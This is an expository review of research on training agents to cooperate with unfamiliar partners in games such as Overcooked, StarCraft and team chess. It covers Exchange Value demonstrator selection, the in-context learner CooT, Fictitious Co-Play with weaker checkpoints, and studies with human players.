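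The two filters also keep different games. Both leave six recordings, each of one cook, but the filter by Exchange Value keeps A's and B's recordings from their games with D, the worst partner in the group. The filter by team score discards every game D played. An agent that will meet strangers may learn more from seeing A cope with D than from another smooth game between A and B.

A cook can have a negative Exchange Value and still help a team. These scores fit a rule in which A adds 6 points to any team, B adds 4, C adds 2 and D subtracts 2. C's Exchange Value is negative because a random replacement would add more on average. If A had never been recorded, C's Exchange Value would be 1, and C would pass the same threshold.

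The measure is closely related to the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a group's earnings among its members. To compute a Shapley value, one lets players join a team one by one in random order and averages how much the score rises when player $i$ joins. This requires scores for teams of every size, which a kitchen for two or a football match can't supply. Where those scores do exist, and there are $n$ players who score $v(N)$ all together, Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that

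$$EV_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(SV_i - \frac{v(N)}{n}\right)$$

where $SV_i$ is the Shapley value. The two measures therefore rank players in the same order, but Exchange Values always add up to zero. If one player scores 2 alone, another scores 4 alone and the two score 10 together, their Shapley values are 4 and 6 and their Exchange Values are −2 and 2.

Cloning then proceeds as usual, except that the loss ignores everyone at or below a threshold $c$:

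$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_n} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\cdot \mathbf{1}\left[EV_n > c\right]$$

The set $\mathcal{D}_n$ contains the situations $s$ that demonstrator $n$ faced and the actions $a$ that $n$ took. The last factor is 1 for a demonstrator above the threshold and 0 for the rest. Raising $c$ selects better demonstrators but leaves fewer recordings.

### Missing pairs and missing names

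Few real datasets contain every possible team. If the recorded teams are a random sample, the difference between the two averages is still unbiased, but it is very noisy for a player who appears in only a few games.

Individual players are even harder to assess when the data are anonymous. Suppose the only recordings are of A and B, who scored 10 together, and C and D, who scored 0. Both players in each pair then get the same estimate. This happens throughout any dataset that gives players a new identity for every game, such as the public recordings of people playing Overcooked.

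Franzmeyer and colleagues deal with this by grouping players who seem alike and estimating one Exchange Value per group. They choose the grouping that spreads the players' Exchange Values as widely as possible, since a random grouping would give every group nearly the same value. They also use behaviour when players are anonymous. In Overcooked, they count how often each player chose each action in the 200 most common situations, then sort the players into three groups with similar habits. A search then adjusts these initial groups to widen the spread of Exchange Values, with a small penalty for moving away from them.

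They prove that widening the spread amounts to grouping players by their true contributions if a team's score is the sum of fixed contributions from each player. The four cooks meet this condition, but players who depend on a shared convention do not, because the same player can add a lot to the score with one partner and nothing with another.

In simulated kitchens, where each player's true quality was known, the search over Exchange Values alone cut the variation in quality within groups by about 89% compared with random grouping. This result was with half of the possible teams observed. Nobody can run the same check on the human recordings, because the players' true contributions are unknown.

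### How well the selected clones play

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the method in three settings. The simplest was a tragedy of the commons, in which agents draw on a shared resource that regrows by a quarter at each step but never recovers if they exhaust it. The demonstrators followed simple rules, such as taking 10 units every time or taking a fixed share of what was left. The method copied only those above the 90th percentile, or one or two of the twelve. In groups of three, clones of the selected demonstrators left 10,577 units at the end, compared with 5,324 for clones trained on the best games and 2,694 for clones trained on all demonstrators. The agent that consumed least also did better among clones of the selected demonstrators, with 44.2 units compared with 4.6 and 2.4 in the other two groups.

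The Overcooked experiments used two kitchens: Cramped Room, where the cooks share a small space, and Coordination Ring, where they move around a central counter. Each simulated dataset came from 100 artificial cooks. In one, the cooks ranged evenly from near-optimal to hostile. In the other, three quarters were near-optimal and a quarter were saboteurs, who tended to block the square next to the counter. A third dataset came from human players. The method copied the top half of the contributors in each dataset.

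The third setting was StarCraft, where teams of three to six units fought battles. The demonstrators were agents saved at the start, middle and end of their training, and the method copied the top third.

| Demonstrators | Clone of everyone | Clone of the best games | Clone of the best contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room, a quarter saboteurs | 40.8 | 64.8 | 104.2 |
| Cramped Room, people | 153.3 | 163.3 | 170.9 |
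| Coordination Ring, evenly mixed | 15.4 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| Coordination Ring, a quarter saboteurs | 10.4 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Coordination Ring, people | 104.9 | 102.2 | 114.9 |
| StarCraft, scenario 2s3z | 12.1 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| StarCraft, scenario 3s_vs_5z | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.3 |
| StarCraft, scenario 6h_vs_8z | 8.6 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

The method helps most when some demonstrators are saboteurs and the recordings clearly identify them. With human players, who rarely try to ruin a game, it scores about a tenth higher than plain cloning. This gain is still notable because the recordings were anonymous, so the method had to infer who had contributed what.

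In Coordination Ring with a quarter saboteurs, cloning the best contributors scored 12.4, below the 14.6 from cloning the best games. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. One possible reason is that the dataset contained very little success to assign credit for. The average game earned 3 points, although a single soup is worth 20. More than half of all pairs would have contained no saboteur, so even the good cooks must usually have failed.

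For the StarCraft scores, Franzmeyer and colleagues first discarded the low-scoring games and then picked the best contributors from the rest, which worked significantly better than selecting by contribution alone. They suspect that some agents block all progress in the low-scoring games. A good player can't show much in such a game, but discarding it also removes evidence of how good players handle a hopeless teammate.

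### Teamwork with copies

In all these tests, every player was a copy of the learned policy, so the results are self-play scores and don't directly measure how well the policy plays with unfamiliar partners.

In the tragedy of the commons, filling every seat with restrained agents removes the temptation problem that makes the game interesting, and it can hide how the group would fare with a stranger. The resource starts at 200 units, so it regrows by 50 in the first step. Ten restrained clones that take 3 units each use only 30, and the stock rises. If a stranger who takes 30 replaces one clone, the group uses 57 units per step, and the stock runs out in the tenth step. A clone of a demonstrator who always takes 3 has no way to react.

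The saboteur datasets may also give the method an advantage that a test without difficult partners can't measure. A clone of the good cooks is trained on how they act when someone blocks the counter, so it might handle a difficult partner better than other clones.

A better test would place a single clone in teams whose members were all absent from the training data, using the swap that Stone and colleagues proposed for ad hoc teamwork. This would take little effort with simulated demonstrators, since the partners are programs that can be rerun.

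Without such a test, a demonstrator's Exchange Value is weak evidence about coordination with strangers, because it averages over one particular set of partners. For example, suppose two cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen score 1 if they walk in the same direction and 0 if they don't. Six of ten demonstrators walk clockwise, four walk anticlockwise, and all are equally skilled. The clockwise cooks have an Exchange Value of 0.11 and the others −0.17. Training only on demonstrators with positive values produces a clone that always walks clockwise, so it scores 1 with a copy of itself and 0 with an anticlockwise stranger. The same method would have kept the anticlockwise cooks if they had been the majority.

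The partner-shift bound doesn't help here because it limits the loss only if the new partner acts much like the old ones. Selecting demonstrators can make coordination worse by removing the recordings that showed the minority convention.

Suppose one of the clockwise cooks is replaced by a cook who follows whichever direction the partner takes. The new cook scores 1 with everybody and has an Exchange Value of 0.56, while the remaining clockwise cooks drop to 0 and the anticlockwise ones have −0.14. So the measure can identify an adaptable demonstrator if the other demonstrators differ enough that adapting helps.

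Copying an adaptable cook is harder than finding one. The clone chooses its action from the current situation alone, so it can follow a partner only if the partner's direction is visible at that moment. If the cook remembered the direction from an earlier game, the training data would contain both left and right turns for the same situation, and the clone would learn to pick between them at random. Two copies of a follower might also wait for each other to start. The best teammate in the group could then score below an ordinary clockwise cook in a test with copies in every seat.

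### Reusing what worked with past partners

To copy how a demonstrator adapts, an agent needs information about its current partner. PLASTIC, which Samuel Barrett and colleagues developed for ad hoc teamwork in the 2010s, keeps what it learned with each past teammate. It watches a new partner's actions to estimate which past teammate the partner most resembles, then plays the policy that suited that teammate. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) classes PLASTIC as policy selection.

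A simple version of the idea uses Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent has already learned to play with two kinds of cook. One fills the top pot 90% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If a newcomer fills the top pot twice, the odds in favour of the first kind rise from even to about 20 to 1, and the agent can wait at the top pot. Two observations are enough because the agent only has to choose between ways of playing it has already learned.

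The approach is less reliable when the newcomer resembles neither kind of cook. Suppose the newcomer strictly alternates between the pots. The first kind of cook would fill the top pot and then the bottom one with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the second kind would do so with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. After ten such pairs of moves, the agent is therefore 99.7% sure that its partner is the second kind, which prefers the bottom pot. More observations would make the agent more certain, but it would still be at the wrong pot half the time.

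### Learning to respond from the history itself

Wang and colleagues' Coordination Transformer (CooT) does not need to identify the kind of partner it is playing with. It uses in-context learning, in which a trained network adjusts its behaviour to examples in its input without changing its weights. CooT's examples are recent games with its current partner.

Its demonstrators are each trained to work with an unusual partner. A designer creates the partner by giving an artificial cook a private reward in addition to the points for soup, such as a bonus for picking up onions, a penalty for picking up dishes or a small reward for standing still. Reinforcement learning then trains this cook together with the demonstrator, which learns the best response to it. If the cook is penalized for picking up dishes, for example, the demonstrator learns to fetch them.

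For Overcooked, Wang and colleagues used 36 such pairs in each kitchen. They took 21 of them from a population with private rewards of this kind and 15 from a population trained for variety in other ways. One training example consists of five recorded games between a demonstrator and its partner, a separate situation $s$, and the action $\hat a$ that this demonstrator would take there. If $H$ stands for the five games, the network minimises

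$$-\log \pi_\theta(\hat a \mid s, H)$$

This is ordinary cloning except for $H$. The network has to infer from $H$ what sort of partner the demonstrator had, because the situation comes from elsewhere in the data and the network can't succeed by continuing the last recorded game. The full training set had 315,000 examples.

Wang and colleagues tested CooT with 10 held-out partners in each of four kitchens and 15 in a fifth kitchen with several recipes. It played 50 games in a row with each partner, starting with an empty history and then keeping the last five games. They compared it with clones of the same demonstrators and with HSP (Hidden-Utility Self-Play), which uses reinforcement learning to train a single agent to play with a population of partners that have private rewards.

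| Kitchen | Clone, current situation only | Clone with memory of the current game | HSP | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 26.2 | 28.1 | 41.1 | 38.3 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 9.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 46.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 10.8 | 15.2 | 21.4 | 28.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 108.8 | 105.5 | 134.0 | 129.5 |
| Bothway Coordination | 99.0 | 93.6 | 55.0 | 101.9 |
| Average | 50.8 | 52.9 | 56.2 | 68.8 |

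On average, CooT reached 57% of the score that each partner's own best response achieved, compared with 44% for HSP and 40% for the plain clone. The comparison with the clones is the most informative because they learned from the same demonstrators as CooT. Adding memory of the current game raised the clone's average by only 2 points, while CooT, which had access to earlier games, had a much larger lead over the plain clone. CooT also has a different network design, so access to earlier games may not explain the whole difference.

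The gain depends on the kitchen. In Bothway Coordination, where the cooks work in separate areas, a clone that knows nothing about its partner already gets 94% of the best-response score. When the cooks share a ring-shaped kitchen with several recipes, the right action depends on what the partner is making, and the same clone gets 10% while CooT gets 50%. HSP scores slightly higher than CooT in Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages, but the differences are within the variation between training runs.

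Several further experiments suggest that CooT uses the history. Its scores rose over roughly the first 15 games with a new partner. When Wang and colleagues switched partners without warning, CooT took one to six games to reach its usual level with the new one. Shuffling every step of the recorded games during training lowered its score in Coordination Ring from 37.5 to 29.4, so the order of events carries useful information. More history doesn't always help. In the same kitchen, CooT scored 33.9 with one past game, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven, perhaps because older games show how the partner responded to an agent that has since changed its play.

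The variety of demonstrators also matters. Cutting the training pairs from 36 to 12 lowered CooT's score in Coordination Ring by 24% and the plain clone's by 42%.

Wang and colleagues also compared CooT with PACE, which, like PLASTIC, tries to identify the present partner as one of the training partners. PACE averaged 36 points, well below the plain clone. The researchers suggest that matching a new partner to a training partner misleads the agent, and that PACE's several parts made its training unstable. Because of the second problem, the result doesn't show that identifying partners is a bad idea in general.

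In a football simulation, CooT controlled one of three attackers and played with ten unseen pairs of teammates. It scored 2.5 goals per episode, compared with 2.0 for the plain clone and 1.5 for HSP. Given the variation between runs, the scores for CooT and the plain clone overlap.

### How new the new partners were

The held-out partners were new individuals, and Wang and colleagues checked that they were not near-copies of the training partners. The demonstrators scored low when paired with the held-out partners, so memorising one demonstrator would not have been enough. Wang and colleagues also compared action choices in 10,000 situations and found that the training partners differed more from the held-out partners than a random policy did. This second check is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a random policy gives some probability to every action and so never differs extremely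 from any partner.

Still, both groups of partners came largely from the same procedure, which assigned private rewards for a short list of kitchen events. A particular cook who avoids dishes was new to CooT, but its training had included cooks with preferences about dishes, onions and standing still. CooT's results therefore show transfer to new partners of a familiar kind.

A study with 36 participants tested four agents with people, who are outside that family. Each person played eight games in Coordination Ring with each agent, without knowing which was which. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT, 53.0 with an agent trained on a varied population, 51.0 with the plain clone and 40.5 with HSP. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. HSP had scored highest with artificial partners in the same kitchen, so the ranking in simulation was a poor guide to the ranking with people.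 Participants still complained that CooT blocked their way or ignored a partly full pot.

### A harder test of in-context learning

Jing and colleagues tested sequence models with an unfamiliar kind of partner in the ICRL4AHT benchmark, which uses OvercookedV2, a harder version of the game. In this version, each cook sees only a five-by-five area, the wanted recipe changes after each correct delivery, and a wrong delivery deducts 20 points.

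To build the training data, Jing and colleagues started with 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning. For each partner, they trained a new agent to play with it and recorded the agent's progress from beginner to expert. They kept the runs that ended well and improved most, which reduced the data from 1.2 billion steps to about 150 million.

The hand-written test partners fall into four families with five variants each. The least capable family does little without help, while the most capable cooks and delivers by itself. In most situations, the test partners choose a different action than the training partners do.

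Jing and colleagues tested two main ways of learning from the recordings. Algorithm Distillation trains a network to copy the learner's actions throughout the learner's training, so that the network might also learn how to improve. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, on which CooT is based, is given some earlier experience with the partner and copies what the fully trained expert would do. They also trained a third agent on the same recordings using reinforcement learning.

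In familiar kitchens, the three averaged 8.1, 7.4 and 8.3 points, and an agent that moved at random averaged 7.4. In new kitchens, the three averaged 2.6, 6.9 and 3.4, all below the random agent's 8.0.

The random agent did so well because of the most capable partners. In four of the six familiar kitchens, these partners earned 35 to 40 points with a random teammate, so almost any agent that kept out of the way would have scored about the same. Without that family of partners, the averages in familiar kitchens fall to 1.7 for Algorithm Distillation, 0.8 for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and 1.3 for random play, all close to zero given that one correct delivery is worth 20 points.

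Even this average combines some success with serious failures. In one wide kitchen, the two trained networks averaged 5.5 and 9.1 points across all partners, compared with 0.2 for the random agent, so they had learned something about cooking. In another, they scored −18.0 and −23.4 with the least capable partners, while the random agent scored 0. An agent that has learned to deliver soup can lose points by delivering the wrong one, which a random agent rarely does.

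Jing and colleagues tried to get the networks to improve over their 100 games with each partner by giving them longer histories, making them larger, using a different kind of memory, and giving them direct access to the partner's actions. Some of these changes helped a little in some kitchens, but none produced clear learning from game to game.

This seems to contradict the results for CooT, which uses a similar network and number of past games. The greater distance between training and test partners may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because Jing and colleagues also tried held-out partners of the same kind as the training ones. Scores were moderately better, but the networks still hardly improved with experience. The games differ as well. In the standard version of Overcooked, each cook sees the entire kitchen, whereas a cook who sees only five squares across may miss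 most of what the partner does. The earlier games in CooT's training examples show an expert playing with its partner, while those in the benchmark come from an agent that was still learning. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

### What the two kinds of demonstrator teach

An agent that copies the best contributors learns a good habit, such as waiting at the top pot, which is useful with anyone who works as they do. An agent that copies specialists, and is also shown what their partners had been doing, can learn a rule for responding to its partner, such as "wait at the pot your partner has been filling". That rule also works with a cook who prefers the bottom pot, provided the training partners didn't all use the same pot. If they all used the top one, the rule and the habit would fit the recordings equally well.

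The two approaches also require different data. Exchange Values need only a score for each game and can be estimated, though less accurately, even when players appear once under a throwaway name. CooT needs histories of several consecutive games with the same partner, played by demonstrators who have adapted to that particular partner. Wang and colleagues could produce these histories because they had a simulator and could train a specialist for every artificial cook. Anonymous recordings of single games don't contain them, however good the players are.

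Specialists already know their partner by the time anyone records them, so they have no reason to test whether the other cook will take an onion from the counter or give way in a corridor. A network that copies them gets examples of working with a known partner, but none of getting to know a new one. Recordings of agents that are still learning do contain some of that early exploration, which is why Algorithm Distillation uses them. In the benchmark, however, training on such recordings was not enough to make the network explore in the same way with its own partner.

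## Experiments that vary the partner's skill

CooT's test partners differed mainly in what they preferred to do in the kitchen. Partners also differ in skill, and records of experts rarely show how to work with a weak partner.

In a common-payoff game, a partner's mistake does the most damage when the agent was relying on the partner's help. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Overcooked. A human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, and the agent stands at a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the kitchen's layout, the fastest plan is for the human to add the onion and the agent to serve the soup. But the human goes for a dish. An agent that expects the human to make the best move also goes for a dish, so nobody adds the onion.

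Carroll and colleagues built a planner that worked out a near-optimal plan for both cooks and replanned whenever the partner departed from it. It did very well with a copy of itself but far worse with a model trained to imitate human players, because each new plan still assumed a near-perfect partner.

An agent can only learn when to stop waiting for help if help sometimes fails to come during training. Suppose a skilled cook brings an onion within ten steps 95% of the time, and an unskilled cook does so 5% of the time. If both are equally common and no onion has come after ten steps, the partner is 95% likely to be unskilled, and the agent should fetch the onion itself. An agent trained only with skilled cooks has rarely needed to do this.

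### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues obtained weak partners with little extra computation by taking them from the same training runs that produce strong ones. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has two stages.

In the first stage, 32 agents train separately by self-play for a billion steps each. The program saves a copy of each agent, called a checkpoint, every ten million steps. It then keeps three checkpoints per agent: the untrained network, the one whose score is closest to half the agent's final score, and the fully trained agent. This gives 96 partners from 32 training runs.

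In the second stage, the partners stop learning, and a new agent trains by reinforcement learning to score well with all of them. If $p_{i,k}$ is checkpoint $k$ of agent $i$, the new agent's policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{k=1}^{3} J(\pi, p_{i,k})$$

The partners can't adjust to the new agent, so it has to adjust to them. Its memory of the game so far lets it treat a partner who brings ingredients differently from one who wanders.

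Strouse and colleagues removed the early and middle checkpoints to find out which kind of variety mattered. They also tried partners with different network designs. The table gives the average number of deliveries per game.

| Test partner | FCP | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Mixed self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
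| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

A third of the mixed group was untrained, a third half-trained and a third fully trained, although Strouse and colleagues describe the group as skilled. If the untrained third did as badly as the separate untrained group, the agent without checkpoints would have averaged about 9.9 deliveries with the rest of the mixed group, and FCP about 12.5. Practice with weak partners therefore seems to have helped FCP work with better ones too.

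A range of skill also mattered more than the number of partners. When paired with the human clone, an FCP agent trained on the checkpoints of just 4 self-play agents made 8.4 deliveries, while the agent trained with 32 fully trained partners made 4.7. Going from 32 self-play agents to 128 added almost nothing.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games across five kitchens, with a changing sequence of agents, and earned 10 cents for every dish served. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 3.4 dishes per game. Teams with FCP delivered significantly more dishes than teams with any other agent, including the version without early and middle checkpoints.

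One of those other agents was trained as a best response to a human model, a clone built from half of the recorded human play, or five games per kitchen. FCP outscored it with people and with a clone built from the other half of the recordings. Participants also preferred FCP, but only narrowly (p = 0.047). So artificial partners with varied skills can prepare an agent better than a single clone made from a few games. A larger or more varied set of human models might do better, and Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

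The recorded movements suggest why training with weak partners helped. People stood still most of the time, which agents trained only with capable partners rarely encounter. FCP and the agent trained with the clone had both encountered such partners in training. In most kitchens, FCP also moved more than the other agents, a sign that it got stuck less often, and it used both pots about equally, as the participants did.

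### Chess with a weak teammate

In Overcooked, an agent can make up for a weak partner by doing more of the work itself. Some chess formats prevent this. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) had teams of one strong and one weak program play each other in two such formats. In the tag-team format, a coin toss before every move decides which teammate makes it, and the two can't consult. In hand and brain, the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chooses the move.

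The weak player was Maia, a clone trained on games between people rated about 1100 on the website Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile. The standard strong player was Leela, an open-source program that learned by self-play and plays far above human level. Hamade and colleagues designed three alternatives to Leela:

- The tree agent searches future positions using only Maia's move probabilities and evaluations, so it plans as if everyone played like Maia.
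- The expector agent uses models of the other players to find the move with the best average result, given who might move next.
- The attuned agent is a copy of Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

In the tag-team format, the expector looks two moves beyond its own. A strong (1) or weak (0) player may make each of them, which gives four equally likely combinations $s$. If $w(m,s)$ is the chance of winning after move $m$ and combination $s$, the expector chooses

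$$m^* = \arg\max_m \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s \in \{00,01,10,11\}} w(m,s)$$

For example, suppose a brilliant move gives a 60% chance of winning if a strong teammate follows it up and 30% if a weak one does, while a plainer move gives 52% with the strong teammate and 48% with the weak one. Leela would play the brilliant move, even though it averages 45% when a coin toss decides which teammate follows up and the plainer move averages 50%.

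Each agent's team then played Leela's team, with Maia as the weak player on both sides. The table shows the percentage of points won, counting a draw as half a point, so 50 means the teams were equal. The last column shows how the agents did alone against Leela in ordinary chess.

| Strong player's seat | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
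| Expector | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Attuned | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 (tag-team version), 4.5 (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

The tree agent almost never wins a point against Leela when playing alone, yet its team beat Leela's team in both formats. Strength at a game and compatibility with a weak partner are therefore different abilities. A team with a second Maia in place of the strong player lost badly, so playing like the partner isn't enough either.

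Improving one of these abilities can even reduce the other. Hamade and colleagues trained another attuned agent to predict only Leela's moves in the team games, not Maia's. Playing alone against Leela, this agent scored 36.5%, far more than the original, but its tag-team score was 52%, compared with the original's 55%. Learning the moves of Maia, the weak player, apparently made the original agent better at team play but worse on its own.

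However, much of the advantage came from exploiting the weak player on the other team. A version of the expector that only set traps for the opposing Maia scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to help its own Maia scored 57%. The attuned agent showed no immediate helping effect. A cooperative kitchen task has no opponent to exploit, so the 57% is the better guide to how much this kind of planning helps cooperation.

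Agents designed for a stronger Maia, based on players rated 1900, still beat Leela's team when the weak players were 1100-rated Maias. Agents designed for the 1100-rated Maia often failed to beat Leela's team when the stronger Maia took its place, with scores as low as 37.5%. Hamade and colleagues suspect that agents built for weak players make riskier moves to set traps, which backfire when a better player sees through them.

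They also tested the expector with clones of 23 individual Lichess players, using a generic Maia of similar rating as its model of each player. The median score was 53.3%, and the expector's win was statistically significant for 18 of the 23. For two other players, an expector with a model of the exact player scored 68% and 66.5%, compared with 57% and 53% with a generic model. A rough model of a partner's skill is therefore useful, but a model of the specific partner is much better.

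Another test replaced Maia with Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, weakened to the level of the 1100-rated Maia. The expector and attuned agents designed for Maia both fell to 44%. Equally skilled partners can make very different mistakes, and an agent that has learned to handle one set of mistakes may be no help with another.

No people played in these experiments, but *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) gives some support for using Maia in their place. In a team with Leela, Maia still showed most of the human biases tested, such as a preference for captures and checks, but not people's reluctance to move pieces backwards.

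### Estimating what a partner can do

The chess agents had a model of their partner from the start. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) instead had an agent work out a partner's abilities over several tasks. They describe a partner by a list of ones and zeros, such as 1 for "can chop" and 0 for "cannot carry plates". If the partner attempts something it can't do, nothing happens.

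After each task, the agent samples 500 possible lists of the partner's abilities and, for each list, plans how a team with those abilities would have done the task. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. If more than half of the kept lists include an ability, the agent assumes the partner has it. It then plans the next task for both players but carries out only its own part. This estimate can carry over to a new task, unlike a policy trained for one kitchen.

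In the first test, a robot and a simulated human partner with limited abilities tidied five rooms in a simulated household. The robot had to estimate 20 of its partner's abilities. One partner could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, and the other could do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room. The partner corrected the robot whenever its action conflicted with the partner's plan. After five tasks, the robot's estimates were almost perfect. The share of its actions that needed correcting had fallen from about 75% to below 5% with the less capable partner and below 30% with the more capable one.

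In a version of Overcooked with 10 abilities, the agent still misjudged about a fifth of its partner's abilities after five tasks. It assigned fewer jobs that its partner couldn't do, but the share of corrected actions hardly changed for two of the three kinds of partner. Several plans work equally well in this kitchen, so an agent that knows its partner can chop still can't tell whether it will chop now or fetch a plate first.

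Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing 15 games each while the software blocked certain actions. People rarely followed the one plan that the agent predicted for each list of abilities, and the original method got 46% to 75% of the abilities wrong. A revised version, which compared people's play with up to 50 different plans for each list, got 27% to 39% wrong.

The revised method was much more accurate than the original, but under two of the three restrictions it was only slightly more accurate than assuming the partner could do everything. Each of these two restrictions blocked three of the ten abilities. One blocked handling the three vegetables, and the other blocked handling the two plates and delivering dishes. Assuming the partner could do everything would therefore be wrong on 30% of the abilities, while the revised method was wrong on 29% and 27%. The method also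 made its estimates afterward, from recordings, so the study didn't test whether an agent that used them would cooperate better with people.

### Slow and erratic partners

Most beginners can do every action in a game, but slowly or at the wrong moment. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, varied how long an Overcooked partner had to pause between actions. A partner might be quick at preparing ingredients but slow at serving, or the reverse, and the agent could tell it which job to do. Agents trained with many such partners outscored agents trained with one, and they gave new partners more of the work those partners did quickly. When a partner with the opposite strengths took over halfway through a game, the agents reassigned the jobs and output recovered.

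Mon-Williams and colleagues could infer a partner's speed from these agents' memory, even though nobody had told the agents to estimate skill. They could infer it much less well from agents that had trained with equally varied partners but couldn't assign jobs. Varied partners may therefore teach an agent to recognise skill only if it can use the information.

In another experiment, the agents couldn't see their partners, which took random actions between 5% and 95% of the time. Agents trained with the full range of partners still made 9.43 soups per game with new partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner.

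Other recent methods make training partners worse in different ways. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) has each partner finish the task while avoiding a particular situation, which forces it into a less efficient routine. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports tests with partners from beginner to expert level, and its agent scored 22% to 47% higher with people than HiPT, an earlier method. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also train with early, middle and late checkpoints. They can read a partner's skill from their agent's internal state.

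Language models can also struggle when a teammate contributes too little. In a task from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), teammates combine clues to work out who caused a car crash. When one teammate went quiet, models named the right driver in only 20% of runs.

### Unfinished agents and human beginners

Most of this evidence comes from artificial agents used in place of unskilled people. Unlike an untrained network, a human beginner has usually read the instructions, knows the aim is to serve soup, and is slow because the controls are unfamiliar.

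In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) built partners with some of these human limits. In their game, two players have to land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. These partners see the game about a tenth of a second late, need more time to press a button, and miss small changes in speed and tilt.

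Simmons and colleagues compared these partners with 20 people new to the game, using 22 measures of how each played alone. The limits made the agents play more like people, but a gap remained. The limited agents were 4.12 from the human group and ordinary agents were 7.41 from it, while two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. For example, people took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, and the limited agents took 131.

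FCP agents averaged 280 points with new partners from checkpoints, but only about 183 with the limited partners. Most of that drop is because the limited partners are hard to work with; even agents that had trained with other limited partners averaged only 203. The remaining gap of about 20 points may be because training with checkpoints doesn't fully prepare an agent for slow partners. Both types of agent did about equally well with unfamiliar partners of other kinds. Whether practice with slow partners helps agents work with humans has not yet been tested, but a study with 100 people is planned.

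Human beginners also bring habits that an untrained network lacks. *The Convention Gap* (2026) compares how often the cards people play in Hanabi turn out to be playable with how often the literal content of the hints predicts they will be. Even in pairs of beginners, the actual rate was 21.1 percentage points higher than predicted, while in pairs of artificial agents the difference was close to zero. The beginners were already reading more into hints than their literal content, so an agent that treats a beginner's hint as noise, or takes it only literally, would miss part of what the beginner meant.

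Beginners also improve, sometimes within minutes, but FCP's partners stop learning before the new agent meets them, Maia stays at its rating, and Tisnikar and colleagues assume that abilities remain fixed. An agent gains nothing by slowing down to demonstrate a better method to such partners, so these experiments can't show whether it would learn to teach.

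## Studies with human partners in the cooking game Overcooked

People who play with an agent soon notice its habits and adjust to them, which most simulated partners cannot do. Tests with human partners in Overcooked began with the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues, which also started a long dispute over whether an agent needs human demonstrations to work well with people.

The study used five kitchens: Cramped Room, Coordination Ring, Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination, and Counter Circuit. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate area with different things close at hand. Forced Coordination also separates the cooks, and neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the central counter is faster than carrying them around it.

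### The first study

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and recorded games of about 1,200 time steps. They discarded pairs that scored below roughly what one person could have managed alone, which in Cramped Room meant fewer than 11 soups. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. Apart from this cutoff, the demonstrators were not selected for their teamwork.

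The team trained five clones on each half of the games and hand-picked one for training and one for testing, making sure the held-out test clone played slightly better than the training clone. People usually play better than their clones, and the team wanted the test partner to resemble a person in this respect.

In most kitchen layouts, an agent that trained only with a competent behaviour-cloned partner never learned to cook well, because it could leave the work to that partner. Carroll and colleagues therefore started these agents in self-play, where each agent played with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the behaviour-cloned partner.

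When paired with the held-out clone, the best response to the training clone generally scored highest, the training clone came next, and the agents trained without human data scored lowest. Some of these agents trained by ordinary self-play. Others trained in groups of three, where altered copies of the best member replaced the worst. Both kinds did very well with the partners they had trained with, but worse with the held-out clone. Part of this drop came from the clone's weaker cooking, since even an agent trained with that clone scored lower with it than a self-play pair did together. But that agent scored far higher with the clone than the self-play agents did, so most of the rest of the drop came from poor coordination.

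Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of three agents (about 20 people per agent). The best response to the clone scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the agent trained in a group (p < 0.01). It led in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In some cases it also outscored pairs of humans. Carroll and colleagues inferred that it would beat a plain clone in those cases too, since a clone rarely plays better than its demonstrators.

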